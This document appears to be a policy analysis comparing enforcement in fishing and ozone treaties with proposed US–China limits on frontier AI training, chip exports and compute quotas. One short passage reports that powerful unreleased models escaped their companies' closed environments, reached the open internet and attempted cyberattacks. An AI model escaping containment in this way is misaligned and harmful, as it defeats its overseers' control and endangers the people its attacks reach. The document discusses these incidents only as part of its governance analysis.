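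Both sides could call this a success, since Canada got observers and an end to the EU's unilateral quota, and the EU got a larger share. But few states could copy Canada, which had the patrol ships to make an arrest and had protected itself in advance from a legal challenge. Every fishing state would also be worse off if boarding ships on the high seas became the normal response to an objection.

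### Southern bluefin: an extra catch in the name of science

Australia, Japan and New Zealand shared a total catch limit of 11,750 tonnes of southern bluefin tuna, of which Japan had 6,065. Japan believed the stock was recovering and wanted a higher limit. The other two disagreed, and because their treaty required unanimity, the three had no agreed limit for 1998.

Japan kept to its old quota for commercial fishing but caught roughly 1,500 tonnes more that year in what it called an experimental fishing programme, and planned a larger one for 1999. It argued that scientists needed data from areas where boats no longer fished. The scientific point was fair, because catch rates from a shrinking fishing area can mislead. But the boats sold the fish, and Japan could have counted them against its quota.

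Australia closed its ports to Japanese tuna boats and, with New Zealand, took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In August 1999 the tribunal provisionally ordered all three states to keep to their last agreed quotas and to count any experimental catch against them. A year later the arbitrators who were to decide the case revoked the order, ruling that they had no jurisdiction because the 1993 southern bluefin treaty let a party refuse compulsory settlement.

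The three then settled the dispute themselves. Japan replaced its separate programme with joint research, and the members gave outside scientists a larger role in assessing the stock. When they agreed on quotas again in 2003, Japan's was still 6,065 tonnes. The case stopped the extra catch for a season and gave Japan a reason to compromise, although neither court ruled on whether the experiment was lawful.

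### Jack mackerel: two objections before a panel

In 2007 Lodge and colleagues recommended panels of technical experts as a quicker way to settle fisheries disputes. The South Pacific body's review panels are similar, and Russia was the first to use one. In 2013 members set a limit of 360,000 tonnes of jack mackerel for the area the body manages and gave Russia no share because they doubted its reported 2010 catch. Russia objected and proposed a catch for itself.

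The panel agreed that giving Russia nothing was unjustified discrimination. But it rejected Russia's proposal, which would have added fish to a total already shared out among the others. It recommended instead that Russia fish only if the secretariat confirmed that the other members would leave part of the limit uncaught. Russia therefore had no guaranteed tonnage for that year, though members later gave it a regular share.

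Ecuador objected in 2018 to its share of well under 1 per cent, and the panel rejected the objection. Each panel reported within a few months, whereas the International Court took more than three years to decide that it could not hear the halibut case. However, neither panel dispute tested how the procedure works when the objecting member has a large existing share, as Chile does.

### Russia and the ozone limits

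Near the end of the Montreal negotiations, the United States proposed an elaborate procedure for dealing with breaches. Some Europeans suspected a tactic to clutter the agenda, and the parties postponed the question. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how they later set up an Implementation Committee of five members in 1990 and enlarged it to ten in 1992. A party can report another's breach or its own, and the committee discusses the case, publishes a report and recommends action. Only the full meeting of the parties can decide whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend a party's rights under the Protocol.

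The committee first dealt with missing data. By the end of 1995 it had called on 16 parties that persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. The committee also helped to make money from the Multilateral Fund conditional on reporting baseline data. Mauritania, the only country threatened with losing that money, responded almost at once. Little of this work concerned whether the figures were accurate, a weakness that the CFC-11 emissions later exposed.

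Russia was a harder case because its economy had collapsed and, as a developed country under the Protocol, it had to stop making CFCs by 1996. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other parties that they expected to miss their limits. Bulgaria and Poland were easier to deal with than the other three, which needed expensive conversion projects.

None of the five could draw on the Multilateral Fund, which serves only developing countries. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, agreed to help but would pay only after the Implementation Committee approved a country's plan for returning to compliance. This condition gave the committee most of its influence, because it had no money or penalties of its own. It could review each year's progress while Russia was still waiting for funds.

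The parties also allowed Russia to export the chemicals only to a few other former Soviet republics, which were not to resell them. Without that limit, Russian factories could have supplied the customers that other producers had given up, and officials already suspected the factories of supplying the black market in CFCs. Russia objected that the restriction was discriminatory. At their December 1995 meeting, the parties recorded the objection but adopted the decision without a vote.

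Russia missed the first dates in its plan. Donor governments then paid, through the World Bank, to close Russia's remaining CFC and halon factories. Production stopped at the end of 2000, five years late, and Russia's figures for 2001 were back within the limits.

A penalty would not have given Russia the money to convert its factories, and cutting it off from trade would have removed a reason to cooperate. Still, critics can fairly say that Russia was paid to do what it had already promised. Victor adds that parties that were unsure they could meet strict limits had been reluctant to create a stronger procedure.

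### The United States and methyl bromide

The United States avoided a breach by asking for permission first. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical" uses. A use qualified only if it had no technically and economically feasible alternative and if losing the gas threatened to disrupt the market significantly. American strawberry and tomato growers, who fumigated their soil with it, argued that they met both conditions.

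For 2005 the United States asked to use methyl bromide equal to about 39 per cent of its 1991 baseline. The limit in 2004 was 30 per cent, so the request would have let use rise in the year it was supposed to end. The parties could not agree in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March, the first in the Protocol's history. They allowed 8,942 tonnes, or 35 per cent, but limited new production and imports to 30 per cent, so the rest had to come from stocks.

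The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for permitting new production while companies held large stocks. A US appeals court rejected the claim in 2006, treating the parties' decisions on exemptions as political commitments that American courts could not enforce. The parties' terms therefore depended on whether the US government was willing to apply them.

The exemptions still shrank. The United States had to justify each year's request to an expert committee, other countries could show that their growers managed without the gas, and substitutes improved. The last US exemption, for 2016, was 235 tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the baseline. The parties let the United States keep using the gas for 11 years after the deadline but never gave it a permanent exemption.

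### When a large member will not yield

| State and dispute | What the others could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU, halibut | Arrest a boat, then bargain | Share rose from 12.6% to about 19% |
| Japan, southern bluefin | Close ports and seek a court order | Experiment ended, quota unchanged |
| Russia, jack mackerel | Defend the decision before a panel | Could fish only what others left |
| Russia, mackerel | Close ports and refuse fuel | Cap in force, which Russia rejects |
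| Russia, CFCs | Withhold funding and limit exports | Production ended five years late |
| United States, methyl bromide | Refuse or reduce exemptions | Use ended after 11 more years |

Courts did little to settle these disputes. The halibut and southern bluefin cases both failed on jurisdiction, the first because Canada had opted out and the second because the treaty let Japan opt out. States had more influence when the other side needed something from them, as when Russia needed money in the 1990s. Russia needs much less from its neighbours in the mackerel dispute, particularly as EU sanctions have already restricted its fish exports.

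The Montreal parties could also make concessions more easily, because they could give Russia or the United States more time without taking quota from anyone else. A fisheries body can rarely give one member a larger share without reducing another's. Lodge and colleagues regard the failure to share out fishing fairly as the greatest threat to the stability of fisheries agreements.

Disputes are a poor guide to how often that failure occurs. Governments that accept a quota they dislike, or comply because they fear closed ports or lost funding, leave no dispute to study, so these histories probably understate what the agreements achieved. They can also miss the worst breaches. While Australia and New Zealand were suing Japan over an experimental catch of about 1,500 tonnes of southern bluefin a year, fleets may have been failing to report several times that amount. A 2006 market review pointed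 to this under-reporting, and Japan then accepted a cut in its quota to 3,000 tonnes, a far larger change than the lawsuit had brought about.

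## Proposals for limits on frontier AI across rival states

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, and also lists Microsoft's chief executive as a supporter. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, had publicly opposed the idea two days before Amodei's request.

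Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, connect these calls to several recent incidents in which powerful unreleased models escaped the closed environments where companies were running them, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, raise the more general concern that AI is advancing too fast for governments and most other institutions to keep up.

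The company leaders also wanted government to make the slower pace binding on everyone. The US government could bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek in China. Researchers had already drafted several limits that would cover both countries. Most would set a common ceiling, and a few would divide a total into shares.

### Ceilings on a single training run

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the lowest ceiling. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

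The institute's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) sets out how approval would work. Before a medium-sized training run, a government would send a new international agency all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, although the agency could extend its review and could later pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. Companies could keep using their existing models, but any later round of training could take no more than 10^23 FLOP. The agency's council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, much as the Montreal parties allowed essential uses of CFCs.

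*How to Catch a GPU* compares the MIRI agreement with three other proposals from 2025 that specify a ceiling, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. Two of them also limit how fast a group of connected chips may compute.

| Proposal | No training run above | Oversight of runs above | No computing faster than | Oversight of computing faster than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100 chips |
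| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

One H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the speed limits of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Because of these limits, the last two proposals differ more than their shared ceiling suggests. With chips running continuously, developers could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days at 10^20 FLOP per second, but would need more than three years at 10^19.

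The highest ceiling in the table is a thousand times the lowest. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the training of the best models close to 10^27. A ceiling of 10^27 would therefore stop growth at about the present scale, while MIRI's would forbid any run more than a twentieth the size of GPT-4's. MIRI's researchers defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the ceiling too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

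Any fixed ceiling also loosens over time. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after two years what had taken 9 × 10^24. After a little over four years, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would match one at the legal maximum when the treaty began. The Pacific island states have the same problem with their limits on fishing days.

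A treaty agency could keep lowering the limit on computing power, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. MIRI's researchers therefore want to restrict AI research as well. Their treaty text covers research into better training methods, training spread over many ordinary machines, more efficient chips and approaches to AI beyond machine learning. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This part of their plan also has the least precedent in the ozone and fisheries agreements, which limit what people make or catch but leave them free to look for better methods.

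### Who could change the ceiling

Under the treaty text, the agency's director-general could lower the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Ten members would make a quorum, so six states could tighten the limit on everyone, including the United States and China. The Montreal Protocol also lets a majority bind the rest, but it requires two-thirds of those voting.

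The later MIRI agreement gives this power to a council that would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could expand. While they were the only members, neither could outvote the other. The two governments would probably be more willing to sign this version, because each would keep control over its own most important developers. It would be less attractive to France, India or Japan, which would have to accept whatever number the United States and China chose.

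### Chips for members only

Many states train no large models, so they would give up little and gain little by agreeing to a ceiling. The MIRI proposals use access to AI chips as the incentive for them to join. Under the treaty text, the agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties.

The proposed agreement would be stricter about transfers of chipmaking machines than of chips, even between parties. *If Anyone Builds It* explains in its notes that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing new ones.

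Like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, this would make membership a condition of supply. Under the Protocol, however, Colombia could keep buying CFCs before it joined because it had shown that it was complying, whereas a non-party that respected every AI threshold would still have no right to own a large cluster of chips. It could rent computing time in a member country, under monitoring, although the notes suggest that members might withdraw that too, along with access to AI models.

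The text would also restrict trade well beyond AI. Members would need the agency's permission to sell a non-party any computer chip made to a 28-nanometre standard or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones. The threat of losing access to these chips would give almost any government a reason to join, but it is less believable because carrying it out would also hurt the members' own exporters.

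Belfield's plan is much narrower. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell the best AI chips in large quantities only to states that an international agency had found to be regulating their AI developers properly. Belfield estimates that these chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The agreement would need only a few active members at first, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

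Two incentives would hold it together. Chips go out of date so quickly that a state cannot stockpile them and then leave. A government that had regulated its own developers would also not want to sell chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracted AI companies by having no rules. Belfield would address this leakage as the Montreal parties did, by restricting trade with states outside the agreement.

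The Secure Chips Agreement is a trade measure with no shared limit. States with proper safeguards could buy as many chips as they liked. Belfield expects complaints that it divides the world into states that may have the technology and states that may not, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as likely to resent it. China might see it as hostile. Belfield replies that US controls already keep the best chips from China, and that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to them. But Belfield thinks the more likely outcome is an agency of US allies without China, the main rival.

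MIRI's treaty text goes further than any trade measure. If there were credible evidence that any state, whether or not it had joined the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence, other parties could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The drafters call this a last resort and acknowledge that it could escalate. When Canada seized a Spanish trawler over halibut, the two sides settled within weeks, but an attack on a data centre in China or the United States would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

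### Permits under a shared total

A common ceiling does not limit the combined amount of training. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a cap on the total instead. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, cap the total compute these runs could use in a period, and auction permits that developers could then trade. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the cap.

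The number of permits that a run needed would depend on its risk:

*Permits needed* = compute used × risk multiplier

Suppose the cap is 100 permits. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 would need 20 permits for 40 units of compute. One with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need 60 for the same amount. Developers would save money by making their models safer. But the cap would no longer fix total compute, because developers could use 200 units if they all earned a multiplier of 0.5.

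The Montreal Protocol weights chemicals in a similar way, but a tonne of CFC-12 has the same ozone-depleting potential whoever makes it. Christoph's multiplier would come from an independent evaluation of each developer. If an American evaluator gave a Chinese laboratory a multiplier of 1.5 and an American one 0.5, the Chinese laboratory's compute would be weighted three times as heavily, and the Chinese government would want an explanation.

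Christoph lists other difficulties, including developers who split one run into several small ones and monitoring that turns into government surveillance. The scheme is modelled on the EU's carbon market, which issued too many permits at first, and prices crashed. Emissions covered by that market have since fallen by about 47 per cent.

The larger gap in the scheme is that it starts with a regulator. That is reasonable within one country, and the EPA issued CFC allowances to American firms in much this way. But the EPA was dividing up a national limit that countries had already agreed on. Between countries, somebody must first decide how many permits each country's developers can have. A single world auction would avoid that decision by selling permits to the highest bidder, but a government that feared its rival's AI would be unlikely to accept this.

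Bornstein and Bedi propose a scheme to reduce the computation used in running AI models, because they are concerned about energy use and about smaller companies that can't afford enough chips. They describe two ways of giving out free allowances, both of which would apply equally well to training. The simpler one, grandfathering, gives each company a set fraction of its past use, the same method as the Montreal Protocol's percentage cuts. The other, benchmarking, multiplies a company's output by a standard amount of computation per unit of output. If the standard were 50 units per thousand answers, a company that used only 40 could sell the other 10. Bornstein and Bedi note that most carbon markets prefer benchmarking because it rewards efficiency. But allowances then grow with output, so the regulator would have to scale them all down to hold a fixed total.

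Neither method looks promising between the United States and China. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count in which the research group Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. If states used chips as the baseline, China would receive between 5 and 6 per cent of the total. Even if every chip without a named owner were Chinese, China's share would be only 22 per cent. Because US controls have kept chips out of China, this baseline would build the effects of those controls into a permanent entitlement.

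States could also build a quota into the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an added processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. The possible uses they assess include guarantees about the balance of power between states, which they weigh against each state's sovereignty. A cap on what each side's chips could do would be a national quota that needed no court to enforce it. They also consider who could change the rules in the chips, and whether a change should require a consensus or a supermajority. States would still have to agree on each one's share before the hardware could enforce it.

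### Bargaining over who is ahead

The ozone negotiators could treat each party's cuts as a benefit to the others. In AI, a government may care less about how much compute it has than about whether it has more than its rival. For example, if the leading state's largest training run uses 80 units of compute and its rival's uses 40, the leading state may care more about staying ahead than about using all 80 units.

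| Rule | Leader | Rival | Rival as a share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit yet | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Each side halves its largest run | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Common ceiling of 50, at first | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Common ceiling of 50, later | 50 | 50 | 100% |

A percentage cut would preserve the United States' lead over China, while a common ceiling would eliminate it once China caught up. The United States therefore has a reason to prefer the cut, and China the ceiling. MIRI's researchers list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

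Goldstein and Salib start from the same conflict. They argue that China will not agree to any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should aim for a mutual deal and be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get one. Under the ozone treaty, states that stayed outside a large group risked losing trade. Here one great power would be threatening another that could retaliate, so the threat would have to be worth carrying out even at considerable cost to Americans.

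An earlier paper, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), proposed that the two countries jointly back a single laboratory. This would have removed the question of which country came second, but would have required far more trust than a limit does.

Others would rather keep the American lead and control its size. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends that the United States hold its advantage in compute at a fixed, favourable level rather than maximise it, by tying the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of those that China can make. China would get more chips than under a strict ban but would stay behind. The United States could do this without a treaty, which matters because Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse such a position.

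The closer China is to the United States in AI, the more the United States needs a deal. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the argument that slowing down would let China win, saying it misjudges what Beijing can do. The title refers to many Americans' mistaken belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. MIRI's researchers are more concerned. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is close to Finke's estimate of a seven-month lead. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. On those figures, the United States could pause briefly by itself without losing its lead, but not for the decades that MIRI has in mind.

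### When a limit should end

A ban on CFCs can be permanent because substitutes exist. Regulators can raise a catch limit when surveys show that fish stocks have recovered. An AI limit meant to gain time needs a similar way to measure when it can be relaxed, and none of its supporters has one.

MIRI's researchers suggest several conditions for lifting the limit. Scientists should have a record, over years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls against misuse, and any new development should take place in a project that the whole world can monitor. Leaders might also want to deal with mass unemployment or the concentration of power first. These conditions are sensible, but whether they have been met is a matter of judgement. A government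 whose companies stood to gain from lifting the limit would probably accept the evidence sooner than its rival would.

Some people in the field hope for a much shorter pause, in which AI systems would do most of the alignment research. The MIRI researchers think this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. An early system would have to be capable enough to solve alignment and already safe enough to trust with the work. The researchers accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk.

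A government that grew tired of waiting could also give notice and leave. The MIRI plan lets countries keep their AI chips so people can keep using existing models, and a state that left could quickly use those chips for training again. MIRI considered dismantling the chips and the factories, which might have made a return to training take a decade or more, but decided that this would cost too much.

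### The case against limits

Many opponents of a treaty agree that AI is dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes modern AI models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, and supports discussing them with Beijing. But it rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low. On this view, a limit would restrain only the side that obeyed it, and that side's disadvantage would grow with the power of the technology.

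In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts exchange good practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without any negotiation over limits. They would also exclude export controls, open-source models and access to American models from the talks. They point to a meeting in Geneva in 2024 that stalled, and want delegations that combine senior officials with people who understand the technology. They argue that a modest exchange can start now, whereas an arms-control negotiation would probably fail and cause the exchange to fail too.

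Another objection is that a government could easily turn its enforcement powers against domestic critics. To enforce the research restrictions, MIRI's treaty text would let officials interview AI researchers, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors inside organisations. MIRI's researchers accept that this risk is real, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

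That answer depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is, and how soon. Their answer to people who would rather build defences and adapt, as societies have done with most dangerous technologies, depends on the same judgement. They reply that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always cost less than the defence. They treat even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as reason enough to accept every drawback of the plan, including the loss of useful new AI. Someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could accept their reasoning about chips and thresholds and still conclude that the treaty would do more harm than good.

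### What governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and a proposal for a US–China dialogue on AI risks followed. In July, Sheehan (2026) argued for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describing it as modest and pragmatic but vital. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to be more ambitious and use their September talks to discuss slowing development of the most advanced AI.

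By 2026, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) still thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw more hope for cooperation on a few of the worst dangers.

The outcome in September was a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and no state has accepted a quota on AI training. The ozone negotiations also began with an agreement to share information, and binding limits followed two years later, in 1987. But by then governments knew which chemicals they wanted to limit and how much of them each country used.

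## Testing each device against the conditions of frontier AI

### Baselines when capacity triples in a year

Governments could calculate CFC quotas because each could find out what a few factories had made in 1986. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing capacity, which researchers can now estimate fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

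Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers, all of them American. It measures their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
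| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world total, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million. Some of the ranges are wide because outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI development and other business. The US government could find out by ordering the companies to report, as the EPA ordered CFC makers to do in 1987.

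Agreeing on which figure to use for each country would be harder. China's share of the world's AI chips is 5 to 6 per cent in a count of chips with known owners, about 10 per cent in the customs and production records, and 15 per cent in Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large clusters. The figures are from different dates, but the choice of measure could still nearly triple China's quota.

Smuggling complicates the count further. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If those chips counted towards China's baseline, the United States would be rewarding breaches of its own export law. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Governments would have to decide whether that capacity counts towards the country where the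 chips are or the country whose company uses them, as with tuna caught under licence in another state's waters.

Growth causes the most trouble for limits based on past levels. World CFC production was rising by about 6 per cent a year before the Montreal Protocol, so a year-old baseline was close to current output. According to Stanford HAI, AI capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a freeze at last year's level would mean switching off about 70 per cent of the world's AI chips. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a baseline set at the end of 2023 would limit it to about 6 per cent of its end-2025 capacity.

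A future baseline year avoids that shock but rewards whoever builds fastest. Suppose three blocs have 75, 15 and 10 units of capacity and must fit within a total of 50.

| Rule | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity now | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Shares by history | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Even mix of the two | 27.1 | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Shares by history, after A grows by half and B doubles | 36.9 | 9.8 | 3.3 |

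In the last row, B gains 2.3 units of quota by building early, and C loses a third of its quota by not building. A adds 37.5 units of capacity and still ends up slightly worse off, but if it had built nothing while B doubled its capacity, A's quota would have been only 32.6. Each bloc therefore has a reason to build regardless of what the others do, and the extra chips would be available to any bloc that later broke the agreement.

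The parties to the Montreal Protocol prevented this for developed countries by choosing a baseline year that had already ended, and AI negotiators could do the same. But a past year would preserve a distribution that US export controls helped to create. Shares based on history would keep A five times as strong as B, while the even mix would cut A's advantage to just over two to one. A rule based on population, which the Protocol used as a ceiling for developing countries, would give China about four times the American quota. Neither government is likely to accept the other's preferred rule.

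### Passing the limit on to companies

The EPA could enforce the US limit on CFCs because a handful of companies, all subject to American law, made them. AI meets that condition within the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, which gives a regulator a second point of control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company checks that notice before it supplies the chips. This resembles the licences that the Montreal parties require for each shipment of CFCs. The check is weaker for Google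 and Meta, which own their chips, and a developer could try to avoid it by renting from a cloud company in a country without the rule.

Governments would also have to decide what a licence covers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and half to run its products for around a billion users. In 2024, most of its research and training computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A quota on all computing would therefore restrict ordinary use, while a limit on single training runs would leave most of the research untouched.

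Companies that try to slow down without a government limit face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's appeal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers allege that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

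The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and it is not obvious that several executives have made one by praising the same idea in public. But a detailed private deal on how much each company may train would look much more like a cartel dividing up its output. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

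A limit set by government would avoid much of this problem, as the EPA's CFC allowances did for DuPont and its competitors. Critics of AI licensing can reply that those allowances also made it hard for new producers to enter the market. A common ceiling on training runs would protect today's leaders less than company quotas would, because a newcomer could train models up to the same limit.

### The hold over chips

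The Montreal trade bans put the most pressure on countries that could not replace what they stood to lose. AI chips are harder to replace than CFCs, which countries such as South Korea could make themselves. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

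The United States already uses this hold over the supply. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there.

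"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer among small sites. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

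BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, says the aim is to prevent companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The Montreal parties closed a similar gap when they extended their import ban from CFCs to refrigerators that contained them. But BIS had loosened its controls in January 2026, when it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

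China is preparing export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but it doesn't cover foreigners' use of one through a website or app. It also exempts technology that is already public. If China and the United States ever agreed on a limit, both would already have officials and laws for restricting trade with states outside it.

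### Ways round a chip ban

Chinese-made chips are one way around export controls, although supporters of the controls can show how few there are. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

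Sceptics reply that China does not need to match Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses only Huawei chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. At full speed, it could perform 10^27 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs so far, in about 143 days. A real run would take perhaps two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

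A chip ban can keep China well behind the United States in total capacity, but it can't keep China below any ceiling researchers have proposed. It could do both against a country with few chips and no chip industry.

A ban on chips also does nothing about models that already exist. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights (the numbers adjusted in training) of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a developer publishes them, a state outside the agreement can use and modify the model without having trained it. The US government announced in 2025 that it would not enforce a control on exporting some model weights, and the November rule also formally removed that control.

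Companies can also copy part of a stronger model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

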